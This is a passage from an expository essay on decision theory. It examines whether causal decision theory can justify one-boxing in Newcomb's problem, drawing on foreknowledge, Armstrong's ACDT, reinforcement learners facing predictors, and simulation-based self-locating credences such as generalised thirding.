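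When the predictor is imperfect, drawing an arrow from the act to the prediction can lead to a plainly bad choice. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) models a predictor who relies on categories the player belongs to, and in one scenario the player thinks the predictor is right with probability 0.7. In a simpler case, half of all players are northerners, 70% of whom one-box, and half are southerners, 30% of whom one-box. The predictor fills box B for every northerner and for no southerner, so she is right 70% of the time. With the arrow, one-boxing would be worth $700,000 and two-boxing $301,000. But a northerner who knows her method knows that the million is there whatever he does, so he should take both boxes. Even an EDT agent would take both if it knew where it came from.

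The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes the prediction. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), for example, says only that the predictor is highly accurate. We can't infer the method from statistics either. Suppose a predictor examines people before birth and gives a cancer-causing lesion to those she expects to smoke. The figures for smoking and cancer could be the same as in the ordinary smoking lesion problem, but this version has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so a committed one-boxer should presumably not smoke.

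### Foreknowledge caused by the act

The arrow would be correct if the predictor's information came from the act itself. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* uses "foreknowledge" for knowledge caused by the future events it is about. Such knowledge could come from a time traveller, a crystal ball, or an oracle who perceives the future as other people perceive the present. Gallow's knowledge that it will snow in Toronto next winter isn't foreknowledge, because the snow didn't cause it.

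If an oracle like this fills the boxes, the graph is:

act → oracle's vision → contents of box B → payoff

with a second arrow from the act to the payoff. Each arrow stands for a real influence, even though one runs backwards in time. Standard CDT therefore one-boxes, and it would do so even if the oracle were right only 99% of the time. The case is like one where the predictor waits to see the choice before she fills the box, except for the direction of time.

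In one of Gallow's examples, you can take either of two boxes that hold the same amount of money. A predictor put $100 in both if she expected you to take the left one, and $10 in both if she expected you to take the right. An EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box instead of the right. A CDT agent wouldn't pay anything, because both boxes hold the same amount and its choice doesn't affect that amount. If an oracle had instead filled the boxes after seeing the choice in a vision, the CDT agent would also pay up to $90, because choosing the left box would cause both to hold $100.

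A backward arrow isn't always enough, though. In another example, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a decorative sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle tells you that the gift you choose will turn out to be the one with the toy. Her report depends on where the sticker ends up and on what Santa did:

your choice → sticker on the toy or on the coal → oracle's report

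Santa's choice → sticker on the toy or on the coal

The graph now has an arrow from a future event to the oracle's earlier report, but none from your choice to what Santa put in your gift. Putting the sticker on your own gift would be good news about its contents but wouldn't change them, so Gallow says CDT gives you no reason to prefer either gift.

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock disagrees. He would have you first suppose that you put the sticker on your own gift, and only then take the oracle's report into account. Under that supposition the report is true only if you have the toy, so you are certain to have it. If the toy is worth 1 to you, putting the sticker on your gift is worth 1 and putting it on your sister's is worth 0. Gallow takes the report into account first and then holds Santa's choice fixed. Gallow's order seems right for an agent that cares about what its act causes,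 since a sticker can't turn coal into a toy.

If the oracle's report influences where you put the sticker, the arrows also form a loop, which ordinary causal graphs don't allow. Gallow solves this by supposing that your choice doesn't depend on its causal past. This cuts the loop at the choice, as the do-formula would.

### A version of CDT that adds its own arrows

A modeller who knows how the predictor works can use Gallow's distinction to draw the graph. An agent that doesn't know might have to infer the graph from experience. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to do this in the forum post *ACDT*, whose title stands for "(a)causal decision theory". The agent:

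1. Deletes the arrows into its decision, as in CDT, but keeps any information it has already gained from them.
2. Adds possible arrows from its decision to every other node.
3. Works out from its experience which of the resulting graphs is correct.
4. Uses that graph to choose the act with the highest expected utility, as in CDT.

Armstrong takes no position on whether an added arrow represents backward causation or something more complicated, such as a predictor. Adding these arrows may look gratuitous, but he thinks deleting the arrows into the decision was gratuitous too.

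In Newcomb's problem, an ACDT agent that has tried both acts a few times will find that a graph with an arrow from its act to the prediction is more accurate, and it will one-box. Suppose it has played ten games, one-boxing in five and two-boxing in five, and the prediction has matched its act every time. If the graph has a 99% reliable arrow, the probability of those matches is 0.99^10, or about 0.90. If the graph has no connection and the predictor guesses each act half the time, the probability is 0.5^10, or about 0.001. The matches are therefore more than 900 times as likely with the arrow as without it. But an agent that initially thought the arrow was a million times less likely than no arrow would need 21 matches in a row before it thought the arrow more likely than not.

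When the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, it learns that the two always make the same decision, so it cooperates. It doesn't need the concept of an identical program to do this.

Armstrong doesn't discuss the smoking lesion problem, but XOR blackmail raises a similar difficulty. In his version, termites may have caused $1,000,000 of damage to a house, and the blackmailer demands $1,000 by letter. The agent considers adding two arrows to its causal graph, one from paying to the termites and one from paying to the letter. After enough similar cases, it should find that its decision helps predict whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. It then refuses to pay, as a CDT agent would have from the start.

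Whether an ACDT agent would smoke probably depends on where its data come from. If it learns from its own behavior, smoking on some days and not on others, it has the lesion on all of those days or none, so an arrow from smoking to the lesion doesn't make its graph more accurate. But if it learns from a survey of other people, smokers have the lesion more often, and the arrow does make the graph more accurate. Armstrong considers allowing only arrows that reverse the ones the agent has just deleted. This would rule out the arrow to the termites, but not the arrow to the lesion, since the lesion is a direct cause of smoking.

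ACDT comes close to the original claim, because the agent applies CDT's formula to its act and never rewrites itself. But it passes the first two tests only after practice, whereas a TDT agent one-boxes the first time it meets a predictor. Armstrong concedes that his agent learns slowly. It could learn from other players instead, but it would first have to discover that what happens to similar agents is evidence about its own situation. A designer could also speed up the learning by choosing the agent's prior probabilities, and Armstrong thinks that with the right ones the agent would behave much like various existing acausal theories. But the designer would then be supplying much of what the agent was supposed to discover for itself.

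### Why experiments don't settle the matter

The usual way to find out whether one thing affects another is to vary the first at random. An agent could flip a coin in each of 1,000 Newcomb games to decide how many boxes to take. Suppose the coin lands each way 500 times. What the agent learns depends on whether the predictor can foresee the coin:

| What the predictor foresees | Full boxes when the agent took one | Full boxes when the agent took both |
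|---|---|---|
| How each flip will land | about 495 of 500 | about 5 of 500 |
| Only that the agent will flip a coin | about 250 of 500 | about 250 of 500 |

The second row assumes that the predictor fills half the boxes at random when she knows only that the agent will flip a coin. An agent would conclude from the first set of results that the prediction depends on its act, and would one-box, but it would conclude from the second set that the two are unconnected, and would two-box. If it then stopped flipping coins and settled on two-boxing, a predictor who could foresee that decision would start leaving the box empty.

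MacDermott and colleagues require that an outsider assign the acts in such trials unpredictably. This condition is sensible for measuring the effect of a physical intervention, but it also guarantees the two-boxer's result. An experimenter who accepts it would reject the first row of the table as a failed trial, since the predictor may have learned what was coming from something other than the act. A one-boxer would say that the second row is the misleading one, because the agent's real decisions are predictable and the coin flips were not. The experimenter and the one-boxer can agree about all the data and still disagree about which trial is relevant to the choice.

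The identical learners with robotic arms have the same problem, because their random movements may not be independent. Computers usually calculate "random" numbers deterministically from a starting number called a seed. If someone copied the seed along with the rest of the program, the learners would make the same random movements, and each learner's experiments would seem to confirm that it controls every arm. A predictor who knows the seed can likewise predict every random choice an agent makes.

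### What reinforcement learners end up doing

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement: they try actions and favour those that have earned more reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such learners do when rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. In its main example, a developer might have a self-driving car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, without other drivers knowing which, and find that careful driving prevents many accidents and adds little travel time. But once people know that such cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them more often, which would make a policy of careful driving worse than the experiment suggested.

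In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability x that the agent will one-box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. One-boxing pays 10 with probability x and otherwise nothing. Two-boxing pays 15 with probability x and otherwise 5. The expected rewards are:

one-boxing: 10x

two-boxing: 10x + 5

following the policy: x × 10x + (1 − x) × (10x + 5) = 5x + 5

Two-boxing is better by 5 for every x, but the policy's overall payoff is highest when x = 1. An agent that always one-boxes gets 10, while one that always two-boxes gets 5.

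Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate a value for each action and come to choose the actions with the highest estimates. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates for that policy are accurate in the long run, the policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is at least as good as the alternatives, given that the agent follows that policy. Always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy in this version of Newcomb's problem. As long as the learner keeps trying both actions, it finds that two-boxing pays more, so it two-boxes more often. The predictor then predicts two-boxing more often, which lowers the rewards for both actions.

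The same theorem covers the twin problem if the twin follows the learner's policy but makes its own random choices. In a symmetric game against such an opponent, a policy is ratifiable only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to always defect, so a learner of this type can't settle on cooperating.

A learner that stops exploring too early might settle on one-boxing, since it may never learn accurately how much two-boxing would pay. Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, Death has predicted which of two cities you will be in tomorrow and will wait for you there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always picks whichever action currently looks better can't do that, so it never settles. Bell and colleagues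 construct a three-action problem in which even learners that can mix their actions evenly almost surely fail to settle.

These results assume that the predictor knows the policy but can't foresee each random choice. If she predicts the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way she doesn't foresee, Bell and colleagues note that this becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The learner would find that one-boxing pays more on average. They consider the version with private randomness more realistic for AI, because others may be able to read a system's source code and learn its probabilities without knowing each choice in advance.

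The learner's behaviour also depends on what it assigns values to. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that value whole policies instead of single actions. These learners usually settle on the policy with the highest expected reward given that the agent follows it, which in Newcomb's problem is one-boxing. As with CDT agents that choose policies instead of acts, the change comes from what the agent evaluates, and more data about single actions would not have produced it.

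Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) later took this approach in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent compares policies by their expected reward in the worst case it considers possible. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold $10 and the other box always holds $1. The predictor reads the agent's policy and has accuracy α. One-boxing is worth 10α and two-boxing is worth 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

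Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, unlike an EDT agent, which they think misrepresents the causal structure. But they gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting the prediction to its policy, so it had nothing to learn. They also didn't test it on a problem like the smoking lesion, where treating a correlation as an effect of one's policy would be a mistake.

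## Uncertainty about being the predictor's simulation

Defenders of one-boxing have so far needed an arrow that runs backwards in time, or an intervention on something earlier than the act, to put the prediction downstream of the choice. A third approach changes neither the do-formula nor the physical graph. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent, and the simulation deliberates as the agent does and has the same experiences. An agent in front of the boxes then can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice comes before the predictor acts and causes her to fill box B or leave it empty. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested something like this in 2005, and *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies how far it generalises.

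### One-boxing in case you are the simulation

The graph contains only ordinary physical arrows:

simulation's act → contents of box B → original's payoff

original's act → original's payoff

The agent knows the whole graph but not which act is its own. Let q be its credence that it is the simulation, and suppose it cares only about how much money the original gets. If it is the simulation, one-boxing makes the original $1,000,000 richer. If it is the original, one-boxing makes it $1,000 poorer. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

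q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

which means when q is above 1/1001, or just under 0.1%. At q = 0.5, the figure that Cooper and colleagues use, one-boxing is worth $499,500 more than two-boxing.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The predictor really does run a simulation, and fills box B if and only if it one-boxes.
- Nothing the agent can observe tells it which of the two it is.
- The simulation wants the original to have the money.
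- The agent uses the same q to evaluate both acts.

A TDT agent sets a logical node, which determines both the simulation's act and the original's. A CDT agent that is unsure whether it is the simulation affects either the prediction or the original's choice, but never both. It needs no logical node, and it still smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion does not simulate the agent.

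The argument also applies when both boxes are transparent. The predictor could find out how the agent would respond to a full box by simulating it in front of one. An agent that sees the million might be in that simulation, so it has a causal reason to leave the thousand, even taking into account what it sees. The forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* draws a similar conclusion about a problem called counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for a small sum if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she pays the agent a large sum, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. An agent that she asks for money might be the simulation she is running after heads to make this prediction, so it may pay.

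### How likely is it?

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Philosophers disagree about how to form them, and their standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice and erase her memory of the first awakening. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she already knew that she would wake at least once. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because a third of the awakenings would follow heads if the experimenters repeated this many times.

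Cooper and colleagues show that a fallible predictor can put an agent in Sleeping Beauty's position. The predictor flips a fair coin, fills box B at random on heads, and on tails simulates the agent and goes by what the simulation does. Her prediction is right 75% of the time. A halfer gives tails a credence of 1/2 and divides it equally between being the original and being the simulation, so the credence q of being the simulation is 1/4. A thirder gives equal credence to the three possible positions, so q = 1/3. Both values are far above the one-boxing threshold of 1/1001, so a CDT agent one-boxes either way.

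The choice of rule matters for a predictor who is barely better than chance. Suppose she simulates the agent with probability s and otherwise fills the box at random, which makes her accuracy (1 + s)/2. Judged in advance, one-boxing is the better policy when s is above 0.001. The thirder's credence is q = s/(1 + s), and putting this into the inequality above gives exactly the same threshold. The halfer's credence is q = s/2, which gives a threshold about twice as high. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence about both instances at once, so it needs the halfer's rule to get the right threshold:

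| | Halfer one-boxes above an accuracy of | Thirder one-boxes above an accuracy of |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50.10% | 50.05% |
| EDT | 50.05% | 50.025% |

The best policy to choose in advance is to one-box when the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies general versions of the two pairings that get this right. An EDT agent that follows the thirder's rule counts the simulation twice, once as evidence and once as an extra position it might occupy. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists double-counting and Dutch books (sets of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss) among the usual objections to such combinations.

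One can doubt that there is anything to be uncertain about. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a case in which someone scans you in your sleep and runs many slightly different copies of you. You can use physics to describe what happens to every copy, but not to work out which one to expect to wake up as. Some people conclude that the question has no answer and that probabilities don't apply to it. If they are right, q has no correct value, and the argument for one-boxing lacks a premise.

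### Matching the best policy in advance

Newcomb's problem is an easy case because the simulation does what the agent does. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent with suitable self-locating beliefs can follow the best policy in general. The agent chooses a policy, which may be random. A dependence function maps this policy to the policies of "dependants", which are parts of the world, such as predictors or twins, whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. The best policy is the one with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent having it, so their standard is EDT's, applied in advance. They require only that this policy be ratifiable by CDT's standards, not that CDT single it out.

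The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein settled the case of exact copies in 1997. An agent that uses *generalised thirding* gives each position a credence proportional to how many times it should expect an instance of itself to be there. If such an agent follows CDT, every policy that is best in advance is ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues try to reduce other problems to the case of exact copies by describing each dependant as if it ran simulations of the agent.

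Their main example has two twins, Dorothea and Theodora, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and decides on two separate awakenings. Dorothea starts with 2 points, loses 2 if she cooperates, and gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

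so she roughly follows Dorothea but is less decisive. The same function describes someone who simulates Dorothea three times, looks at what the majority do, and copies it with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore think of herself as one of seven instances: herself, or one of three simulations on each of Theodora's two awakenings. Generalised thirding gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation.

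This first approach requires a simulation model that reproduces the dependence exactly. Such a model exists only if the dependence function is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best policy is ratifiable when the model exists.

The second approach works for any continuous function and uses a sequence of simulation models that come closer and closer to the true dependence. Some sequence of ratifiable policies in these models then approaches the best policy, or the set of best policies if several tie. But oddly chosen approximations with many small wiggles can make almost any other policy a limit of ratifiable policies too.

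In the third approach, the simulation model depends on the policy the agent expects to follow and only has to be accurate for small departures from that policy. Such a model exists exactly when the dependence function is differentiable. The best policy is again ratifiable.

*Generalised generalised thirding* (GGT) gets the same result without simulations. Each dependant has a weight that reflects how strongly its policy responds to a small change in the agent's. The agent's credence that it is in a dependant's position is proportional to the dependant's weight times the expected number of times that position comes up. A second function gives what the dependant would do if the agent chose a given act in that position.

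In a second version of the twins' problem, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates on both awakenings with that same probability, so she cooperates on each one with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). A square root is not a polynomial, so no exact simulation model exists. With one choice of weights, Dorothea's credence is 1/6 that she is herself and 5/6 that she is Theodora. If she is herself, cooperating loses her 2 points. If she is Theodora, it raises the chance that she cooperates on both awakenings by 0.2, which is worth 0.6 points. The expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, so she cooperates. Cooperating is also the best policy in advance, worth 2.9 points on average, compared with 2.1 for never cooperating.

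### Ratifiable but bad

A policy can be ratifiable without being any good. In the first version of the twins' problem, three policies pass the test:

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected points, judged in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The third policy is the best possible and the second is the worst, but CDT permits both because it checks only whether one instance could do better if all the others act as expected. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls the policies that pass this test first-order optima, meaning roughly that no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes that CDT's estimates are accurate near the agent's current policy but can be unreasonable far from it.

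Newcomb's problem has the same difficulty if the predictor is more careful. Suppose she runs three simulations and fills box B if at least two of them one-box. Consider an agent that expects every other instance of itself to two-box. If it is a simulation, one-boxing would achieve nothing, because the other two simulations would two-box and box B would stay empty. If it is the original, one-boxing would cost it $1,000. It therefore two-boxes, whatever its credence that it is a simulation, and gets $1,000. A TDT agent would one-box, because it sets the output of all four instances together.

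If the instances can randomise independently, one-boxing except about once in 6,000 times is also ratifiable, and much better. The agent occasionally collects the extra thousand by two-boxing, and the simulations rarely two-box together. The statistician Radford Neal similarly argues in *When to take one box, when to take two* that a player may do best by choosing at random if the predictor runs several unreliable simulations. But a CDT agent can't work out from self-locating beliefs alone which ratifiable policy to expect of itself.

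### Problems that no credences can fix

The positive results need the dependence function to be at least continuous. To show why, Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who gives the agent a bottle of wine. She poisoned the wine beforehand if she foresaw any chance at all that the agent would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

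Suppose the agent expects to follow that policy. Then the wine is certainly safe. If the agent is the one holding the bottle, drinking would gain it a point. If it is part of the predictor's forecast, its choice makes no difference, because the agent with the bottle won't drink. So drinking looks better overall, and the best policy isn't ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that this problem arises under every theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. The agent must give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in situations that its own policy rules out.

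The results also hold only if the instances randomise independently. In another of their examples, the agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or it can decline. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation doesn't take, or in a random box if the simulation declines. If the original and the simulation always make the same random choices, any box the agent takes is empty, so declining is best. But an agent that expects to decline thinks each box has a 50% chance of holding $3. Taking one then seems to gain it $1.50 − $1 = $0.50 on average if it is the original, and to cost nothing if it is the simulation, so it takes a box and loses $1.

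### Predictors who don't simulate

According to *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator. Neal partly agrees, arguing that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a player's thoughts, which is beyond present technology, and that CDT would then recommend taking one box. But he also describes a predictor who uses categories instead of simulation, and he thinks a player facing her should take both boxes. He allows that simulating players may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, under which a player's deliberation normally can't affect what is in the box.

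Between programs, at least, even exact prediction doesn't require simulation, since those that cooperate by Löb's theorem rely on proofs.

At the usual stakes, a thirder will one-box if she thinks there is even a 1% chance that the predictor runs a simulation. But this changes if box A holds enough money. Suppose it holds $200,000, the predictor is 99% accurate, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor runs a simulation. The possibility of being the simulation is then worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, which is less than the sure $200,000 in box A, so CDT recommends two-boxing. TDT still recommends one-boxing, which is worth $990,000, compared with $210,000 for two-boxing.

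Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if nobody runs a simulation. If behavior determines whether something is an instance of the agent, and the prediction always matches the agent's act, then perhaps the agent should treat the prediction as an exact copy. This extends the argument to more predictors but makes the credences hard to take literally. In the second version of the twins' problem, the agent's credence that it is Dorothea can be 1/6 or 1/3, depending on which of two equally permissible models it uses. Both models lead it to cooperate. This helps the theorem, but it suggests that the credences serve to produce the right policy and don't measure how likely anything is.

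GGT also doesn't limit which correlations can count as dependences, because it takes the dependence functions as given, whatever produces them. If a modeller enters the correlation between smoking and the lesion as a dependence, the best policy in advance is to abstain, and GGT makes abstaining ratifiable by giving the agent some credence that it is its own lesion. To pass the smoking test, the modeller has to leave out that correlation but keep the one with the predictor. A literal simulation would justify treating them differently, but GGT was supposed to work without one.

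### What the simulation wants

The 1/1001 threshold assumes that the simulation cares about the original's money. This holds for an agent that wants paperclips to exist in the real world, because its goal is the same whether or not it is a simulation. But if an agent that wants pleasant experiences for itself is the simulation, the predictor may switch it off before anyone opens a real box, so filling that box does nothing for it. Its choice can benefit it only if it is the original, so it two-boxes.

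The agent would need only a little concern for the original to one-box. Let q be the agent's probability that it is the simulation, and suppose the simulation values a dollar going to the original w times as much as the original does. The agent then one-boxes when q × w × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000. At q = 0.5, this holds whenever w is above 0.001.

The predictor can also defeat the argument by changing the simulation slightly. If she simulates an agent with the same decision procedure but different goals, the original can tell from its own goals that it isn't the simulation. Similarly, Yudkowsky's predictor simulates Andy in rooms of every colour except the real one. If Andy knows her method and knows that the real room is green, he can tell from the walls that he is the original. CDT then tells him to take both boxes, even though her prediction is as accurate as before. A TDT agent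 can still one-box when it knows it isn't a simulation, because it cares whether the simulations are deciding the same question as it is, not whether it might be one of them.

### A twin that is not a simulation

With an ordinary twin, neither player simulates the other, but an agent may still be unsure which of the two it is. Suppose it gives each possibility a credence of 0.5, and both players want one of them, Ann, to score well. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers Ann's score by 1 point if the agent is Ann and raises it by 2 points if the agent is her twin. Ann's expected gain is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points, so CDT recommends cooperating.

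But players in a Prisoner's Dilemma usually care about themselves. If the agent wants points for whichever player it turns out to be, it gains one by defecting whether it is Ann or her twin, so uncertainty about its identity makes no difference. *Can you control the past* describes a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. The authorities copy it, move the copy far away, and show both exactly the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars. If the alternative is to keep $1,000, a CDT agent keeps the $1,000 however unsure it is about which copy it is, and so does its twin.

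For this argument to work, even players with the right goals must be unable to tell which player they are. Cooper and colleagues note that differently coloured shoes can prevent CDT from following the best policy, because each twin can look down and see who she is. This is one reason their theory lets an agent give credence to being in positions where it would observe something else. Dorothea cooperates only because she thinks she might be deciding for Theodora while still wanting what is best for Dorothea. It is strange that she needs this belief when her twin is a separate person in another cell. Neal thinks defecting is the correct choice on the assumptions philosophers usually make about the players' motives, so he doesn't ask CDT to produce cooperation.
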